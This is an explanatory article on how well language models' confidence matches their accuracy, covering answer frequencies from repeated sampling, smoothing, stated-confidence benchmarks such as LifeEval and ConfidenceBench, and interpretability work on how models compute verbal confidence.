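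## Counting repeated answers as a probability

An answer frequency is the share of a model's replies to a repeated question that give the same answer, whatever the wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Rwanda 50 times. If 35 replies mean "Kigali", 10 mean "Kampala" and 5 mean "Bujumbura", the answer frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Papers often call the frequency of the most common answer self-consistency.

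Papers differ on whether the main answer counts as agreeing with itself. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts it, so a main answer that appears only once in ten replies gets 0.1. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares it only with the other nine replies, which gives 0. Choosing the most frequent answer also tends to overstate its probability. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the more frequent one gets 0.62 on average with 10 replies and 0.56 with 50.

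### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a definition of calibration for such shares. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the model replies to question x with the text z, and let B be the rule that assigns texts to meanings. The probability of meaning k is

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all texts z with B(z) = k

Repeated sampling estimates these sums. The model's answer is the meaning with the largest π, and that π is its confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if its answers are right 70 percent of the time on questions where its confidence is 0.7.

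This covers only the leading answer. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the true answer, which may rank second or fifth. According to the paper, calibration of all the probabilities is too strong a property to expect in general.

### Why next-token training could produce it

Nothing in next-token training refers to meanings. The paper's explanation has three steps, and only the first has a full proof.

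The first step is that miscalibration leaves room for a lower cross-entropy. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.7 on a set of questions, but it gets only 60 percent of them right. Multiply the probability of every text that expresses the leading answer by 9/14, then rescale. The leading answer drops to 0.6, the others rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in total, and the cross-entropy falls by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats per question

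The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its cross-entropy.

The second step assumes that a base model should already have made every such improvement that is easy for it to learn, because pre-training minimises cross-entropy. Earlier theoretical work supports this assumption by proving a weaker statement.

The third step is to identify which adjustments are easy for a model to represent. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. In the example, a reply that begins with "Kigali" needs the factor 9/14, and one that begins with "Kampala" needs 1. If 70 percent of the replies that begin with "The" name Kigali, that token needs 0.7 × 9/14 + 0.3 = 0.75. To find these factors, the model must predict what its reply will mean before writing it, but it doesn't have to predict whether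 the reply is right. The paper proves that, given these predictions, a small extra computation is enough to represent the adjustment. It does not prove that training finds it.

The argument therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation undermine the second step, because their objectives are not cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning undermines the third, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The second step also requires questions that resemble the training data, so the argument allows for miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

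### Results for direct answers and for reasoning

The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and reply style. Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA are hard for GPT-4o. The other two contain mathematics questions. GSM8K is at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition problems. Each model answered up to 10,000 questions per dataset, giving 50 replies to each question at temperature 1. Five examples in the prompt set the reply style, which was a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. A program extracted the final answers to most of the mathematics questions. For the factual questions, another language model judged which replies meant the same.

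Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration did not improve with model size or accuracy. The table shows a smoothed version of ECE for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Reply style | 4B, base | 8B, base | 14B, base | 4B, tuned | 8B, tuned | 14B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
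| Sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 means that the tuned model almost always repeated its answer to a question and was almost always wrong. That is strange even for competition problems answered without any working, and replies in an unexpected format may explain some of it. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences still show severe overconfidence.

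Reasoning made the base models underconfident. Suppose each run has a 70 percent chance of reaching the right answer, and the other runs reach many different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one in nearly every vote, but its share is only 0.7. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats, even though the leading answer is almost never wrong. Multiplying the log probabilities by a number above 1 would remove much of that loss.

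In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found a similar pattern in longer texts. They compared base models' uncertainty about text the models generated with the models' cross-entropy on human writing. The two should match, but uncertainty grew as the generated text got longer, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input and errors accumulate. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty and raised the cross-entropy, and the largest tuned models were too certain. They used encyclopaedia articles, stories and code, so their results support the explanation for mathematics only indirectly.

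Reasoning lowered the calibration error of the tuned Qwen3 models. The theory does not cover this case, because tuning has already broken one of its assumptions. Reasoning can lower an overconfident model's calibration error by making more of its answers correct or its wrong answers more varied. On GSM8K, however, tuned models that reasoned were underconfident.

The researchers also tested the third step directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small set of added parameters to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Across the 15 combinations of model and reply style, calibration was good where this prediction worked well. The poor predictions came from the reasoning style and from the smallest model answering in sentences. This agrees with the theory, but with so few combinations, something else about reasoning could explain the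 pattern.

### Answers that never appear

Counting can produce an infinite loss even when the model is calibrated over meanings. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.1 is missing from about 35 percent of batches of ten replies (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Counting then assigns that answer a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if the answer is correct. Drawing more samples makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

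In practice, the raw shares of sampled answers often give the true answer a probability of zero. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports sampling ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 questions. All ten were correct on 48.2 percent of the questions. None were correct on 36.5 percent, so the raw shares gave the true answer a probability of zero on those questions.

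The standard remedy is to add a small count to every class before dividing. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, analyses the oldest version, which Laplace proposed for two classes. With n samples, d classes and Nₖ replies for class k,

pₖ = (Nₖ + 1) / (n + d)

A variant by Krichevsky and Trofimov adds one half instead of 1. Suppose a model classifies the same news article ten times, choosing one of four topics each time. The table gives each topic's probability and, in brackets, the loss in nats if that topic is correct.

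| Topic | Replies | Raw share | Add one | Add one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 7 | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.57 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.47) |
| Technology | 2 | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.21 (1.54) | 0.21 (1.57) |
| World | 1 | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.14 (1.95) | 0.13 (2.08) |
| Sports | 0 | 0 (infinite) | 0.07 (2.64) | 0.04 (3.18) |

Adding one to each count raises the loss by 0.2 nats when the correct answer is "Business" and lowers it from infinity to 2.64 nats when the correct answer is "Sports". Unlike a fixed floor, the correction shrinks as the number of samples grows.

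With many classes, adding one to each class's count can outweigh the actual replies. If all ten replies to a bank customer's question name the same one of 77 intents, that intent gets a probability of only 11/87, or 0.13. Adding 1/77 to each count instead gives it 0.91 and leaves 0.001 for each of the others. The better choice depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong, and measuring that requires labelled examples.

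Mourtada also gives a limit on the cost of estimating probabilities from counts. If outcomes follow the model's own answer probabilities, add-one smoothing raises the expected cross-entropy above that of the exact probabilities by at most

ln(1 + (d − 1)/(n + 1))

With add-one smoothing, ten samples that all give the correct answer still have a cross-entropy loss of 0.09 nats for two classes, 0.24 for four and 2.07 for 77. With fifty samples, the loss for 77 classes falls to 0.91. Open-ended questions have no fixed list of classes, so the user has to add a group such as "any other answer" before smoothing.

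### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Sampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer. If the model has learned something false, or tends to pick one option regardless of its content, every reply can be wrong in the same way. More samples bring the share of replies with that answer closer to the model's probability of giving it, which may be far from the probability that the answer is correct.

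Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens, using 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from the GPT-4.1 family. The table shows results from 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The Brier score compares the most common answer's share of the samples with whether that answer was right.

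| Model | Average share of leading answer | Leading answer correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. In 77 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. If an answer's share is used as the probability that it is right, the loss for each of these errors is at least −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. The average loss on these cases is therefore at least 0.48 × 1.61 = 0.77 nats, even if every correct answer had a share of 1, compared with 0.69 nats from always predicting 0.5.

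Smoothing does not solve this, and taking more samples makes it worse. Suppose a model's samples all agree on every four-option question, but the answer is wrong 48 percent of the time. With add-one smoothing, ten samples give the true option a probability of 1/14 when the model is wrong, and the average cross-entropy is 1.39 nats, about the same as giving each option 0.25. With fifty samples, that probability falls to 1/54 and the cross-entropy rises to 1.94 nats. Labelled questions could be used to recalibrate the unanimous share to 52 percent, but no recalibration of the shares can separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones.

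Some of the agreement between repeated answers came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same leading answer in every order for 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for 35 percent. Shuffling the options between samples would make this effect of order show up as disagreement between the answers.

Asking a second model is only a partial check. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Given their preferences for particular letters, about five matches would be expected by chance. Ding notes that the answer key seems to be wrong for a few questions, which would make some correct answers look like shared errors.

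Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They took ten samples per prompt from 12 tuned and reasoning models on science and arithmetic questions, including GPQA, and found that answer frequencies were well calibrated throughout. They write that repeated errors could undermine the method but did not do so systematically in their tests.

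The set-ups differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues had the models reason at length and judge each option separately, so a preference for one letter could not produce agreement. Their summary statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also a weak test of calibration because it is perfect whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. A model whose accuracy rises linearly from 40 percent at a confidence of 0.5 to 60 percent at 1.0 would have a perfect correlation, even though its unanimous answers are wrong 40 percent of the time. Their reliability diagrams are better evidence of calibration than the correlations.

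Another possible fix is to change the token probabilities before sampling. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) argue for this over heuristics that fix the temperature in advance. A higher temperature makes an overconfident model's replies vary more, but a wrong answer will still make up most of them if each of its tokens has a probability near 1.

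### Paying for fewer samples

Halving the standard error of an answer's share of the replies takes four times as many replies, and long reasoning makes each reply expensive. The reasoning models that Müller and colleagues tested averaged 4,194 tokens per reply on GPQA. At GPT-6 Sol's price, 50 replies of that length would cost $2.10 per question.

Stopping once the replies agree reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 in Ding's simulations, without making the leading answers less accurate. However, it distorts each answer's share of the replies, which is used as its estimated probability. If sampling stops after three identical replies, an answer with a probability of 0.8 has a 51 percent chance of being given in all of the first three, and its estimated probability would then be 1.

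*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* checks whether one additional reply matches the main one, instead of estimating a precise share of matching replies for every question. It pools these yes-or-no results across many questions to recalibrate a confidence score that takes less compute. If the score is 0.9 on 1,000 questions and the second reply matches on 700, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.7. The method doesn't need known correct answers, but it recalibrates the score to agreement, so an error that the model repeats still gets a high probability.

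## Stated confidence in recent models: two tests

Measuring an answer frequency takes ten or more replies, while asking a model how sure it is takes only one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that asking often gave better calibrated numbers. They put trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA to five tuned models, and asked each for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Their baseline, which they call the model's conditional probability, was an answer frequency estimated from ten sampled replies per question, because many of the models' makers did not release token probabilities.

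The stated probabilities had a lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including all five on TriviaQA:

| TriviaQA | ECE, answer frequency | ECE, stated | Brier score, answer frequency | Brier score, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
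| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.156 | 0.186 |

Estienne and colleagues object that the baseline has the best Brier score of any method in the study for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2. They attribute this to the other methods' weaker discrimination and, like Ferrer and Ramos, prefer to judge by the proper score.

The objection holds for TriviaQA, but two details weaken it. Tian and colleagues computed the Brier scores after temperature scaling, which had already corrected some of the baseline's overconfidence. The two methods can also answer the same question differently. The most common of ten replies may be right more often than a single reply, and that alone would improve the Brier score. On the other two datasets, the stated probabilities had the better Brier score in nine of ten cases.

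Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, shows more clearly how ECE can mislead. On SciQ, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. After temperature scaling, however, the single guess had the better Brier score, 0.165 against 0.185. The four-guess prompt had improved the scale of the probabilities, which temperature scaling can also do with one fitted parameter.

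### Eleven models on six kinds of question

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with an analysis plan registered in advance. It compared five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models, all from 2024 or 2025. Stated confidence averaged 88 percent and accuracy 79 percent. The paper's results for each question set imply averages of 81 and 72 percent if every question counts equally, which leaves the gap at 9 points.

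The gap varies widely between question sets. These are averages over the eleven models:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Judging whether a given answer is correct | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
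| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The average for the logic puzzles combines four models that solved at least 95 percent of them with seven that solved between 29 and 45 percent. GPT-4o was right on 36 percent, with an average confidence of 86 percent. Reporting 86 percent for every answer would give a cross-entropy of 1.29 nats for whether its answers were right, about twice the 0.65 nats from always reporting 36 percent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right on 97 percent of the same puzzles but underconfident, with an average confidence of 82 percent. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped every question on which any model gave a reply they could not score.

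For the second row of the table, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told the model that it had written them. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average probability of 96 percent. This fits the earlier finding that tuned models rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own turn.

### LifeEval: questions with a known probability

Most tests can compare a stated probability only with whether the answer was right. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed, provides the true probability for comparison. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which he will die and estimates the probability that this guess is within 5 years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the starting age and sex also vary.

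The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each age i and sex s, these give the share qᵢ(s) of people reaching that age who die before their next birthday. For a guess k and a margin r, the probability that a person of sex s who has reached age a dies within the range is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σᵢ Sᵢ(a, s) · qᵢ(s), summed over i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ(a, s) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, the product of 1 − qⱼ(s) for every age j from a to i − 1. Suppose that 55 percent of men alive at 25 reach 79 and that 6 percent of those die before turning 80. Age 79 then adds 0.033 to the sum.

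The best possible guesses would be right 56.8 percent of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models came within 4 points of that, so they differed little in their guesses but a great deal in their confidence:

| Model | Type | True probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
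| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

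The slope in the last column measures how fast overconfidence grows as the questions get harder, where difficulty is 1 minus the success rate of the best possible guess. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if confidence does not fall at all. Confidence barely fell for Claude Haiku 3, which was about as confident of being within 1 year as of being within 20.

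Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from remembering the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for specific table values in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence of them in 71 to 72 percent of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but almost never in replies from the two Claude reasoning models. When replies with any sign of recall are excluded, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has an ECE of 0.037 and Claude Sonnet 4 has an ECE of 0.071, while the chat models' ECEs range from 0.084 to 0.270. Recall therefore does not explain all of the advantage.

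The gap between reasoning and chat models is also much smaller on some of the other question sets. On science questions the average ECE was 0.06 for the reasoning models and 0.07 for the chat models, and on reading comprehension it was 0.14 and 0.16. More reasoning helps on LifeEval because a model can work out the probability from general knowledge about lifespans, which is a different task from judging whether it has misremembered a fact.

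### The hard-easy effect

On the hardest LifeEval questions, those with a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect.

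Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex, these averages give a lower bound on how much the models' confidence raised the expected cross-entropy, compared with reporting the true probabilities. The increase was at least 0.16 nats per question on the hardest questions and at least 0.05 on the easiest.

Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, while stated confidence rose by 46. On a straight line through the two averages, confidence equals the true probability at about 66 percent. The models are overconfident when the true probability is lower than that and underconfident when it is higher. Whether a test finds overconfidence on average then depends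 largely on how hard its questions are.

A hard-easy effect can appear even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of one half of a quiz correctly and 30 percent of the other half, but states 60 percent confidence on every question because it cannot distinguish the two halves. It is calibrated, since 60 percent of all its answers are right. But a researcher who sorts the questions by difficulty will find it 30 points overconfident on the hard half and 30 points underconfident on the easy half.

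This defence does not work for LifeEval, because the margin is part of the question. A phrase such as "within 1 year" gives a model the information it needs to lower its confidence, and DeepSeek-R1 lowered its almost as far as it should have.

Training a model to be calibrated doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

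### Round numbers

On LifeEval, the chat models stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5 percent in 91 percent of replies, and the reasoning models did so in 61 percent. The share would be about 20 percent if the models had used all whole percentages equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close, at 18 percent. Michael and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for three models, and fewer than 1 percent of those probabilities were multiples of 5 percent.

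Rounding alone has little effect on the expected Brier score. Moving a correct probability to the nearest multiple of 5 percent shifts it by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the score. Expected cross-entropy also changes little in the middle of the scale, but at the ends the effect can be large, and rounding 98 percent up to 100 makes the expected loss infinite.

The larger problem is that models use only a few of the round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (earlier titled *Rescaling confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, arithmetic and TruthfulQA questions. Each model's three most common values accounted for between 78 and 92 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42 percent of questions and was right on 85 percent of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68 percent of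 questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

At face value, Gemini's figures imply an infinite cross-entropy, because it gave some wrong answers 100 percent confidence. If probabilities are floored at 0.01, each of these errors adds 4.6 nats to the total, and together they add 0.66 nats to the average over all questions. Always reporting the model's overall accuracy of 78 percent as its confidence would give a cross-entropy of 0.53 nats. The same paper reports an AUC of 0.79 for Gemini's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If they all described a single pool of questions, the AUC could not exceed about 0.57. Either the results differ widely among the three datasets being averaged, or one of the numbers is wrong.

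When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better for every model. On a measure where 1 means that confidence uses all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the ratings out, and they stayed near 100. A 95 is seven eighths of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, but 95% of the way up a scale from 0 to 100, so a model that writes 95 on both is expressing different levels of confidence.

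Repeated confidence values also make methods hard to compare. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on the film reviews of SST-2 and chose 95 percent more than half the time. They study a score that tracks accuracy as a user rejects the least confident predictions. With so many ties, the score depends on how the evaluator draws the curve between the few distinct values. Switching from straight lines to steps moved the answer-frequency method from worst to best.

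Using more distinct probability values does not guarantee better calibration. In the small hobby test *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than the newer Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that companies cannot train on them. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over. Another quarter are exact calculations, and a third group asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The last group consists of facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question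 three times, with a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was correct. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The published Brier score compares the probability of the chosen answer with whether that answer was right. The table lists this score for the leading systems, the three reasoning settings of GPT-5, and the five lowest-ranked models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

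| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy | Brier score over all four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.32 |
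| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.79 |
| Random guesser reporting 25% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.75 |

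ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, and they name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best because of its Brier score. But the two models' scores are equal to three decimals, and each varies by more than that between runs. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it cannot settle which model is better calibrated. The ECE column bears more directly on the claim. It puts Opus slightly ahead of Gemini, but the human volunteer and GPT-5 at standard effort ahead of both.

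The fifth column shows what stated confidence contributes to each score. Gemini would score 0.143 if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy, and its stated confidences reduce that by 28 percent. The reduction is 44 percent for Opus and 50 percent for the volunteer. Opus's confidences better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but Gemini ties with Opus because it gets more answers right.

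Five models have a worse Brier score than a guesser who picks at random and reports 25 percent confidence. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each forecaster predicts whether its own answers are right, and a guesser's answers are easy to predict because they are usually wrong. Someone who was right 5 percent of the time and reported 5 percent confidence would score 0.048, better than every model in the study.

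Scoring the probabilities of all four options removes the problem, since every system then forecasts the same thing. Suppose a model gives its answer probability p and divides the rest equally among the other three options. The summed squared error is (4/3)(1 − p)² if the answer is right and (4/3)p² + 2/3 if it is wrong. With B for the published Brier score and a for accuracy, the average is

(4/3)B + (2/3)(1 − a)

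On this score, four of the five models clearly beat the guesser's 0.75. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, also has the best probabilities, assuming an equal split.

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is still worse than the guesser. Its confidences were nearly all either close to 25 percent or above 80, and had little relation to whether its answers were right. Its Brier score of 0.367 also implies a cross-entropy of at least 0.90 nats for whether its answers are right, compared with 0.693 for always saying 50 percent. This bound holds because −ln q is at least 2.455 times (1 − q)² for any probability q of the actual outcome.

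The values near 25 percent may be partly due to the prompt, which defines 25 as guessing randomly among the four options. The stronger models were underconfident on the supposedly unknowable questions, where they often wrote 25 but were right much more often than that. These questions were evidently easier to guess than their author intended.

### Reasoning effort

GPT-5's three settings use the same model and differ only in how much it reasons before answering. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort. The scores at low effort had a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs, so three runs are only weak evidence that more reasoning helps. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that any improvement came from the stated confidence.

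Experiments that alter the reasoning provide better evidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports that removing the slow, exploratory parts of a model's reasoning made its calibration significantly worse. Ordinary models became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason in the same slow, exploratory way. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking for step-by-step explanations, but their prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation.

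The benefit may not extend to confidence that a model expresses in words. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, rated how decisive the wording of each reasoning step was and compared the ratings with estimates of the model's internal confidence. The ratings matched the estimates no better in models with reasoning training than in the same models without it. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 percent of a set of olympiad problems and 6 percent of a set of expert questions, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 on the first set to 0.68 on the second.

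### Later models on harder questions

Those expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that has also been used to test later models. Models give an answer and a confidence for each question, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports their root mean square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, so it is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. When the exam was released, models had accuracies below 10 percent and calibration errors above 80. By late November 2026, the leading model answered 54.8 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39.

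The next two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50 and 46.44 percent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 percentage points. The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which gives Scale's results as of May 2026, identifies the second as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first model's average confidence can't have been above about 67 percent, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed this error. Gemini would have had an error of 54 points if it had claimed 100 percent confidence every time. Squaring the error, written as a fraction, gives the calibration part of the Brier score, which is about 0.04 for the first model and 0.26 for Gemini. Gemini's calibration part alone is larger than the total score of 0.25 it would have received by always saying 50 percent.

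The same model tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. Its accuracy was 83 percent there, with an ECE of 0.086, and 78 percent in Dai and Wang's tests, with an ECE of 0.15. The prompts and error measures differ, but the pattern fits the hard-easy effect. The exam's selection process adds to this pattern, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed. That favours questions with a plausible wrong answer, which later models may also give.

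## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

A model that writes "90 percent" may be reporting something it has computed about its answer, or it may be imitating how people talk when they answer questions. It is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone, because either process could produce the overconfidence described above. In 2026, several research teams examined the internals of open models to find out.

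A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. Attention heads update it with information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks transform each token's activation separately. Researchers can fit a probe, a linear formula that uses an activation to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activation contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activation and checking whether the stated confidence changes too.

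### A value stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) studies when a model computes its confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the activation at the line break reflects the answer but not the request. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have begun to assess its answer before reaching the request.

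The researchers changed activations in several ways:

- **Steering.** They added the difference between typical high-confidence and low-confidence activations at the line break, or subtracted it. The rating rose or fell accordingly, most strongly when they did this at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon just before the rating, the same change worked best at layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break, it had no effect.
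- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's activations with averages, which pushed the rating to the lowest category. Putting back the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered part of the confidence.
- **Swapping.** They moved the line-break activation from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, which lowered the second rating. The reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the activation carries confidence and not just the content of the answer.
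- **Blocking.** With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break. This changed about 21 percent of ratings, compared with about 10 percent for a control token. Stopping it from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

These results are evidence against pure imitation, since the rating depends on a value specific to the answer. But the blocking left about four in five ratings unchanged, and with the longer prompt it had no effect, so the information must also reach the rating by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the written reasoning also carried information about confidence, and disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

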